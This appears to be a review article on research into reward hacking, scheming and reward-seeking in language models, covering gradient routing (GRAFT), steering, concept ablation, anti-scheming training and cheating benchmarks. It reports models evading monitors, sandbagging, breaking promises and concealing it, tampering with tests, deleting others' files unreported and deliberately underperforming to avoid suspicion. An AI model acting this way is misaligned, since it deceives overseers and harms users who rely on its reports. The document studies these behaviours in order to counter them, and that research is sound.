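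Cloud and colleagues explain this by an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. The model then makes fewer mistakes on those stories, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. Absorption seems to extend to related subjects. In a 700-million-parameter model, the researchers routed only 20 virology-related tokens. After they deleted the chosen neurons, repaired the general damage and retrained the model on two biology texts, its error was 0.182 higher than before on biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The difference was almost as large when they left the 20 tokens out of the measurement.

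The researchers also tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning, on a five-by-five grid where an agent could finish at a diamond or a ghost. The trainer wanted diamonds but could check the result only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when the trainer could check and to head for nearby ghosts otherwise. With gradient routing, the network had one module for each destination, and checked episodes updated only the matching module. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. With 5% of episodes checked, this did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

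### GRAFT step by step

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted the idea to reward hacking in language models. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of neurons to every layer. The "retain" set is for behaviour the developer wants to keep, and the "forget" set is for behaviour to remove. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets together add about 0.7% to the number of weights. Each training step goes as follows:

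1. With both sets active, the model attempts the training tasks, and the grader scores the attempts as usual.
2. A monitor flags the attempts it recognises as cheats.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both sets. Flagged rollouts update only the forget set, at double strength.
4. With the forget set switched off, the model attempts tasks from a separate environment that has no loopholes. These rollouts update only the retain set.

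At the end, the developer deletes the forget set and deploys the rest. If $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $g_i$ is the direction that makes it more likely, the two updates are

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{retain}} \propto \sum_{\text{unflagged}} A_i g_i + \sum_{\text{loophole-free}} A_i g_i$$

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{forget}} \propto \sum_{\text{unflagged}} A_i g_i + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} A_i g_i$$

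The doubling compensates for a flagged rollout changing only one set instead of two. Without the doubling, flagged cheats would spread more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

Ward and colleagues also leave flagged rollouts out of the group average. Suppose four flagged cheats and six honest solutions score 1, and six failures score 0. The average of all 16 is 0.625, so before rescaling, each honest solution would get an advantage of +0.375 and each failure −0.625. The retain set learns only from those twelve rollouts, whose advantages would add up to −1.5. Averaging only the twelve gives 0.5, and their advantages then add up to zero.

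Training includes a loophole-free environment because, without it, the retain set would always work alongside the forget set and could come to depend on neurons that the developer is going to delete.

### Why fooling the monitor earns nothing extra

Suppose a task allows two cheats worth 1 point each, and the monitor catches only one. With a penalty or screening, training favours the cheat the monitor misses, as it did in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Under GRAFT, both cheats earn the full point, so the policy gains nothing by switching to the undetected one.

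Visible cheats can also crowd out hidden ones. A hidden cheat that is the only success in a group of 16 attempts has an advantage of +3.87. If twelve of the other attempts pass by visible cheating and three fail, GRAFT's formula gives the hidden cheat an advantage of about +1.92. Hidden cheats also appear less often as visible cheats take up more of the rollouts.

Any hidden cheats that do appear still update the retain set. Ward and colleagues suggest two reasons why this may do little harm, though they have only limited evidence for either. The forget set may already make such cheats likely, which leaves training less to change, as in inoculation prompting. Or the forget set may absorb most of what the model learns from the cheats.

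### A cheat the monitor could not see

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and Khalifa and colleagues' number game. After fine-tuning on data that included a few cheats, the model cheated 4.7% of the time. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the check that it had used each number exactly once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first type of cheat. The loophole-free environment contained ordinary programming problems.

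Without countermeasures, the model learned to replace the test in most rollouts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a reward penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but instead removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of rollouts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who knew only about the test replacement would have thought the penalized model was honest.

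With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts while both sets were active. Deleting the forget set reduced cheating of all kinds to 1.6%, below the starting rate. Ward and colleagues report that honest success rose roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, but their detailed results show a rise of 19 points, from 60.2% to 79.2%. The other two cheats never became common during training, so this experiment is better evidence that GRAFT keeps hidden cheats from spreading than that it can remove them after they have spread.

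Routing was essential to the result. When the researchers updated both sets on every rollout and then deleted one, the model solved about as many problems but still cheated on about 22%. Training only on the loophole-free problems didn't teach the model to cheat, but it improved the model's play only slightly. Leaving those problems out of GRAFT made no significant difference.

GRAFT's advantage was smaller in a version where only half of the prompts had loopholes. The model could then practise honest solutions on the other half, and inoculation prompting did about as well as GRAFT.

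The forget set had learned something broader than a single way of cheating. On programming problems with editable tests, the model with both sets active cheated 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly cheated by listing the expected outputs, which the number game does not allow. Deleting the forget set lowered the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five further versions with less familiar prompts, the forget set made little difference to cheating, and deleting it lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

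### Smaller and larger models

Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks. In one, the model answers questions about objects and earns a small bonus for including "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" in answers about colour. The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". When detected words incurred a reward penalty, the model learned to use "indeed", for example by saying that a banana is indeed yellow.

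Across the six tasks, penalties and screening mostly replaced visible cheats with hidden ones. After deletion, the GRAFT model cheated least often, even though in some tasks it had used hidden cheats throughout training. In these runs, the retain set practised alone on the same tasks rather than in a separate loophole-free environment, and flagged cheats were penalised, which gave it some incentive to avoid the monitor. Even when the monitor caught only 10% of the cheats it could recognise, GRAFT often reduced cheating substantially, but the resulting model also often solved fewer tasks than the one trained with the penalty.

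The result can depend on which cheats the monitor detects. In an addition task with the same bonus words, the monitor originally detected only "indeed". When the researchers swapped the detected and undetected words, the final model cheated about 60% of the time.

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models' work at a command line. Half of the records contained reward hacking, and only a fifth of those had labels. The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, whereas the model without fine-tuning and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30% of the time. A model trained without routing cheated about 80% of the time.

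Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an instruction to cheat isn't always desirable, since the user may have a good reason for giving it. Without that instruction, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each method was trained only once.

### How GRAFT can fail

GRAFT can't teach a skill that never appears in the rollouts. In a harder version of a number-sorting task, the model couldn't distinguish the prompts that had a loophole, so it tried the cheat on all of them and produced no correctly sorted lists to learn from. A reward penalty did slightly better on this version because it made honest attempts worthwhile on more prompts.

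Some useful learning can also end up in the forget set, because honest rollouts update both sets. A monitor with many false positives, such as Wong and colleagues' probe at its lowest cut-off, would presumably make this worse, because the honest rollouts it flagged would update only the forget set.

The monitors in Ward and colleagues' RL experiments were simple rules with deliberate blind spots, not language models acting as judges. The researchers also chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice. A developer with several monitors could use the reliable ones for penalties and the others for routing.

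### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering changes the model's internal activity instead of choosing which weights to update. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To build a persona vector for a trait such as malice, a developer records the model's activity on malicious answers and on their opposites, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

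During fine-tuning, the developer adds this vector, scaled by $\epsilon$, to the activity $h$ at one or more layers, giving $h + \epsilon v$. Lambert explains that the model can then fit the data with less movement of its own in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training.

A simple calculation illustrates this. Let $a$ be the model's own activity along the vector, and $a^*$ the level that would fit the data best. If the error is $\tfrac12(a + \epsilon - a^*)^2$, training pushes $a$ in proportion to

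$$a^* - a - \epsilon$$

With $a = 0$ and $a^* = 1$, the push is +1 without steering, zero at $\epsilon = 1$ and −1 at $\epsilon = 2$. A vector that is too large therefore makes training push the model away from the trait.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the start of fine-tuning on malicious answers, the training signal pointed slightly towards malice, but adding the vector made it point away. The model trained with the vector scored 33.3 out of 100 for malice, compared with 91.7 without it. On milder data, the scores were 1.3 with the vector and 34.3 without. A random vector of the same size gave almost no protection, so the steering vector was not just a cue that the model associated with malice.

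Preventative steering can also reduce a trait a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model that was already highly malicious and continued training it on the same kind of data. With the vector, it ended 61 points less malicious than without it, while a set of three inoculation prompts changed the result by less than one point. In other tests, fixed single prompts worked better than the set of three, but still much worse than the vector.

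The vector also interferes with useful learning. When every malicious answer was in capital letters, the model wrote 99.4% in capitals after ordinary training but 50.8% after training with the vector. Stronger steering suppressed malice almost completely but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. The method barely reduced hallucination, lowering the score from 99.3 to 86.0.

The evidence from RL is less encouraging. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that steering prevented emergent misalignment very well in supervised fine-tuning, but could stop the model from learning the task at all in RL. One likely reason is that the steering vector also changes the model's attempts, so a model pushed towards malice may produce few good answers to reinforce. In Ward and colleagues' number game, steering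 with a reward-hacking vector reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than it did with GRAFT. Dubiński and colleagues say that companies don't commonly use preventative steering in training.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding to it. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, the model trains with

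$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

Strengthening those directions can't help the model fit the data, because the operation deletes them wherever it applies. After training, the developer stops deleting them.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. But each model needed its own sparse autoencoder and a person to interpret its features. Riché and colleagues compared nine set-ups for inoculation adapters and found that, on average, CAFT was worse at suppressing bad traits while keeping good ones than either inoculation prompting or preventative steering, though results varied a great deal between set-ups.

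Nadaf used essentially the same operation when he deleted persona directions and eliminated broad misalignment. Removing those directions from the weight updates while leaving the activity alone had no effect. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that pointed along the malice vector, the model still scored 89.6 for malice. Forcing that part to point away from malice reduced the score to 0.5. Removing an obvious push towards a trait is apparently not enough to prevent it, perhaps because other changes to the weights can produce the trait indirectly.

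*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that discourages fine-tuning from strengthening a chosen set of features. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the intended task. But the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

### Steering the finished model

Developers can also correct a model's internal activations each time it runs, without changing its weights. This is a form of representation engineering. Meek, Cox and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026). The model worked as a programming agent for up to 120 turns on problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

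To find a direction for reward hacking, they compared the model's activity in passages where it was hacking with passages where it declined to. Simply subtracting this direction changes every token of the model's reasoning. Capping changes a token only if its activity along the direction is above a threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v^\top h - \tau)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the unit-length direction and $\tau$ is the threshold. With a threshold of −8, a token at 5 moves down to −8 and a token at −10 stays where it is.

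They also trained a vector directly, to raise the probability of sentences that refused to cheat and lower the probability of sentences that committed to a cheat. The table shows some of the best settings. The last column gives success on the original problems with correct tests.

| Intervention | Cheating | Honest submissions | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
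| Rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping the hacking direction | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Subtracting the hacking direction | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Adding the trained vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each percentage comes from only 60 attempts, so the differences between the successful methods could easily be due to chance. The written rules worked about as well as steering until the researchers added a sentence to the user's message saying that any rule preventing the model from passing the tests did not apply. This undid most of the rules' benefit. The researchers did not give the steered models the same instruction, so it isn't known how much of steering's benefit would have remained.

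The hacking direction also had some effect outside programming. Subtracting it, at a strength tuned on separate examples, reduced cheating on *School of Reward Hacks* prompts from 42% to 28%. A vector trained with refusals better suited to these prompts reduced cheating to 6%, but 11% of the answers were degenerate, compared with 4% without steering.

Because the weights don't change, the model is still able and inclined to cheat, so the correction has to stay in place whenever it runs. But training has no chance to adapt to the correction, whereas it did adapt to Wong and colleagues' probes.

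### What developers need to know beforehand

The methods require different kinds of knowledge about the unwanted behaviour.

| Method | Knowledge required | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | A monitor that recognises some of the cheats, and usually a loophole-free environment | During training, followed by deletion |
| Preventative steering | A direction for the trait | During training |
| CAFT | One or more directions for the concept, which someone may have to interpret | During training |
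| Representation engineering | Labelled examples of cheating and refusing | Whenever the model runs |

Developers can find a direction for a general trait like malice without waiting for the model to misbehave, by asking it to play a malicious character. A direction for reward hacking is harder to find. Ward and colleagues built theirs from rollouts in which the model cheated, and Meek and colleagues started with 103 long transcripts, 42 of which contained successful hacks. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts before RL, it would provide very few examples, although a developer could prompt it to cheat or collect examples from an earlier run.

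GRAFT doesn't need such examples in advance, because the monitor can flag cheats when they first appear. The monitor doesn't have to recognise every kind of cheat, but the ones it catches must either displace the others or resemble them closely enough for the forget set to learn both.

A loophole-free environment may be hard to find for realistic work. When Ward and colleagues left out the retain set's separate practice in their small tasks, performance fell to almost zero in two cases and below the starting model's in a third. They suggest using easier tasks for this practice that developers can check thoroughly. These tasks mainly keep the retain set working on its own, so they may not need to be as hard as the tasks the model is supposed to improve on.

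## Does the steering last?

Developers usually put a model through more than one round of training. A model that has learned not to cheat may go through more RL to improve its programming, and then users may give it tasks that nobody tested it on. Its good behaviour can disappear for three reasons: further training may weaken it, it may not carry over to new situations, or the model may have behaved well only because it predicted that a grader would check its work.

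Each possibility needs its own test, because a method can pass one and fail another. Researchers most often test whether the steering holds in new situations. Fewer test whether it survives further training, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did when they tried to undo their trait training by training on bad medical advice. When Anthropic reported in August 2026 on using AI agents to carry out alignment training, it acknowledged that it had not tested whether the gains last through extensive RL on other tasks.

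### Learning to search

RL can weaken safety training even when none of the new tasks are harmful. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool. The models had already learned to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones. The new reward depended only on giving the correct answer in the required format, and the questions came from two standard public datasets.

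The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests. At first the safety training seemed intact, because the trained models refused about as often as the originals. When asked about money laundering, the trained Qwen model declined and searched for its legal consequences. The trained Llama model was already less safe. Although it refused as often as before, it sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it had web search.

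The models behaved much worse when the search came before the refusal. The researchers either told the models to begin with "I need to search for more information" or wrote those words at the start of the response. In the money laundering example, the original Qwen model then made a harmless search and stopped, while the trained one made three searches, each about a different step of the crime. Some models searched for harmful material even after the researchers had written a refusal for them.

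A language model scored the safety of each search query, and these scores fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. The paper's summary says the fall is relative to the original models, but the detailed results seem to compare the trained models with and without the added words, so it is unclear how much RL reduced safety. The added words also made the original models less safe, so some of the weakness existed before RL. But the trained models did worse than the originals at every model size and with both RL algorithms.

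Yang and colleagues blame a conflict between RL and safety training. RL rewards queries that closely repeat the question because they tend to find the answer, but safety training had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a safer query. The researchers found that, even before RL, the models had a direction of activity that influenced how safe their queries were. RL gradually moved the models' activity towards the harmful end of that direction.

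The standard objective for this kind of training includes a KL penalty, but it offers little protection here. The penalty measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on the training prompts, which were all harmless questions. The model can stay close to the reference on those prompts and still change a great deal in how it responds to a request for help laundering money.

The researchers prevented the damage by lowering the reward for queries whose internal activity moved towards the harmful end. Safety returned to its original level within 200 training steps, with no loss of accuracy and only 0.3% more computing. This penalty resembles the probe penalty that Wong and colleagues' policies learned to evade, but here a separate model judged the queries themselves, so evading the penalty alone would not have earned a good score. The larger difficulty is that a developer has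 to discover the erosion before designing a penalty for it, and ordinary refusal tests had missed it.

Yang and colleagues also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fine-tuning on harmless text eroded safety training. Refusals seem easier to undo than the gaps in knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues created by filtering, presumably because a model that refuses a task still has the ability to do it.

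### More training after an anti-scheming course

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to make good behaviour general. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. A model is scheming when it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. As a practical measure of scheming, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

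Researchers gave OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini a short list of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained the models to read and reason about the principles before acting. A model that has learned why it should not deceive people might be more likely to apply that reason in a new setting than a model that has only learned which answers to avoid.

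Other researchers independently built the tests, which covered more than 180 environments and used tasks quite different from the training ones. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The researchers then trained the improved o4-mini further with RL aimed at its capabilities. In one test, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop its developers from deploying it, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. It did so in none of 600 attempts before the extra training and in 14 afterwards.

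That is only 2.3%, but it is too many to be chance, and none of the 14 responses mentioned the principles. In many of them, the model tried to work out how the test would be scored, wrongly concluded that its developers wanted a low score, and produced one. Such reasoning became about 12 percentage points more common in this test. The average increase across all the tests was smaller but still statistically significant. The paper omits this analysis because the researchers did not have time to check it thoroughly, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, the extra training taught the model to think about the grader instead of the principles, and did not give it a new wish to deceive.

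### Realistic conversations and groups of agents

The anti-scheming training had much less effect on ordinary conversations. In OpenAI's tests on chats representative of real use, where a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it had not, deception fell by a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The reduction in the purpose-built tests was about 97%, but the two were measured differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

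OpenAI does not fully understand the difference, but one possible reason is that the models recognised the purpose-built tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Both the anti-scheming training and ordinary capabilities training had made the models more likely to notice that they were in a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, which would not help in real use.

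Standard tests can also miss behaviour that seems to be gone but returns in response to a particular cue, as in Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment. The cue may come from another AI system. Developers usually test one agent at a time, but agents now often work in groups and read each other's output.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

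Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the earlier one. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat later faced a different problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had only seen an empty record before. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

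These experiments involved no training, so the models' weights did not change. As in Roth and colleagues' word games, one visible, successful cheat was enough to change the models' later behavior. A low cheating rate for agents working alone is therefore weak evidence of how often the same agents would cheat in a team.

### Why a good score cannot reveal the aim

A model that gets a perfect result on a varied set of tests may be doing what its developer wants, or only what it expects a grader to reward. The same would be true of a perfect result on programming tests whose flaws had all been fixed.

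*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines this possibility. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model in training, an automatic scorer in a test, or a monitor in deployment. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. For example, a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader. A reward-seeker may never cheat if it expects the grader to catch the cheating.

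The effect of a good score on the odds between the two explanations is

$$\frac{P(\text{seeker} \mid \text{good score})}{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{good score})} = \frac{P(\text{seeker})}{P(\text{aligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{good score} \mid \text{seeker})}{P(\text{good score} \mid \text{aligned})}$$

If a reward-seeker and an aligned model are equally likely to score well, the last fraction is 1 and a good score doesn't help the developer tell which one it has. A good score can even be evidence of reward-seeking. Suppose some graders are faulty, so an aligned model passes each test 98% of the time and a reward-seeker 99%. A perfect record on 100 independent tests then multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by about 2.8. Developers still need good scores because they can rule out models that are openly harmful or incompetent.

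Adding more varied training tasks doesn't solve this problem the way moving the coin did in CoinRun, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will do well on any task a developer adds. If it predicts wrongly, training may correct its beliefs about the grader without changing its aim.

The difference matters when the grader is flawed or absent. An aligned model would still do what its developers want, but a reward-seeker would have no reason to. Some reward-seekers might want approval for its own sake, while others might want it to avoid being changed, so that they can pursue another goal later. Højmark and colleagues' measurement does not distinguish between the two, although the second kind is more dangerous once oversight ends.

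### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

To separate the two explanations, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. Describing the grader in the prompt would be simplest, but capable models often distrust such descriptions. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and wrote its code the way the user preferred. That choice looks aligned, but the model may have made it because it thought the real evaluators would approve.

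They therefore put the beliefs into the weights by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, as Jose and Stastny had done with beliefs about reward hacking. The documents included invented news articles, company memos and academic papers. They described what a grader rewards but never showed models acting on it, so that the model being trained could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

Changing a single belief turned out to be misleading. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. To rule out the second explanation, the documents describe the grader and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, as having opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature and the other authority prefers its opposite, while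 a second copy learns the reverse.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, the researchers define the result as

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. The two terms are the rates at which the first and second copies produce the feature. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more often than the other authority, and a negative gap means the opposite.

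The plain difference works poorly when a feature is already very common or very rare. A model that uses double quotation marks 97% of the time, for example, can hardly use them more. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore replaced each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\log\big(R/(1-R)\big)$. On that scale, a rise from 97% to 99.5% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 86%, because both multiply the odds by about six.

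The first experiments used three choices of programming style with no right answer: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a single compact expression) or a loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors quietly or stop at once. The documents described which styles the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership preferred, and which a fictional European Union law required. The law served as a comparison because a model should have little reason to obey it when choosing quotation marks.

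Before relying on the gap, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose aims they knew. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-OSS 120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That is plausible, but the method's one clear failure was a false signal of reward-seeking.

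### The gap grew as o3 trained

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training, from the RL run that developed o3's capabilities. None had been through safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style, pair of authorities and direction of conflict, then gave the copies 14 kinds of programming task.

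Averaged over the tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly, whichever authority it conflicted with. When neither authority in the conflict was the grader, the gap changed little. This makes some alternative explanations less likely. For example, if later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents, they should also have responded more strongly to conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership.

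The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task called Broken Promises, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma. The models may seek reward less on those latter tasks, or they may fail to recall the documents while working on them. These two explanations are hard to distinguish with this method, so a small gap is poor evidence that a model isn't reward-seeking.

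Quotation marks hardly matter, so the researchers also tested honesty. In Broken Promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can complete the task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders demand. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the log-odds calculated from those rates.

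| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's written reasoning sometimes made the choice explicit. In one case, the checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, but concluded that the grader would not pass an honest admission that the task could not be done. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

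The late checkpoint already broke promises at nearly the same rate before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though leadership in that version wanted the task finished. So the low figure of 9% is not evidence of good aims either. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after both sets of documents than before, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made the subject more prominent.

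In a second test, in which the model avoids a penalty by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### A check on known reward hackers

If the method works, models that have learned to cheat for reward should show a larger gap. Højmark and colleagues obtained two such models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. Redwood had trained them from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, the same open models that Yudelson and Ivanov used.

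When choosing between comprehensions and loops on short tasks, GPT-OSS had an average grader gap of 33 percentage points before the reward hacking training and 86 afterwards. Kimi's gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently got the impression that GPT-OSS became reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than one way to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov's reward-hacking models changed little on standard misalignment tests, but those tests don't measure how strongly a model responds to beliefs about its grader.

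Training a model more strongly to cheat can have more visible effects. Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of its own production environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. Its behaviour seemed aimed at getting reward for the task at hand, and Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode.

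Measuring reward-seeking still has serious limits. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they studied only one capabilities run, mostly with short tasks. The wording of the documents may favour one authority, which would distort the absolute size of a gap but could not easily explain a change between checkpoints that learned from the same documents. Fine-tuning could also change the copies in unintended ways, and more capable models may eventually notice planted beliefs. Because these o3 checkpoints had no safety training, the results do not show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward.

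### What developers see in their own runs

OpenAI had already noticed a related change in the written reasoning from the same o3 run. In March 2026, OpenAI described what it calls metagaming, reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to repair code might reason about whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut. The name comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge that their character would not have.

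Metagaming is broader than recognising a test. A model may think that someone could be monitoring its actions without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use. It may also be wrong about what the grader rewards. A model can also reason about the grader and then ignore it, so metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking.

On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model identified the task as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the capabilities run, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capabilities tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming as a whole increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on tasks where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model searched its files for a grader more often, and it began to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever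 it thought was judging it. Researchers had to read many transcripts to work out what some of these terms meant.

Successful reward hacking remained very rare in training during this period, so a developer who tracked only the cheating rate would have missed the change. OpenAI also found none of the malicious characters that appear in emergent misalignment.

Alignment training then had very different effects on different tests. The table compares the last checkpoint of the capabilities run with the released o3.

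| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose so as to be deployed | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Reporting honestly on an impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |

The first row looks like a success, but OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or just stopped writing it down. The second row uses the test on which o4-mini got worse after extra capabilities training. In that case both metagaming and bad behaviour increased, so alignment training does not reliably remove either.

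Metagaming is much rarer in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. These samples came from different models, and the figures count only written reasoning that a filter flagged. A model that knows it is in training could in principle also influence what it learns by choosing what to explore.

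Anthropic has also looked for signs of grader awareness in its models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarise three of its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. Reducing the activity associated with a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

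The third card, for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a single case, whereas the 5% figure gives some idea of frequency. Neither shows how often awareness of a grader changes what a model does, which the grader gap is meant to measure.

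### Cheating in released models

Users deal with released models, which have been through many kinds of training. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 such models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

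The table gives results for eight of the models. The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
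| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

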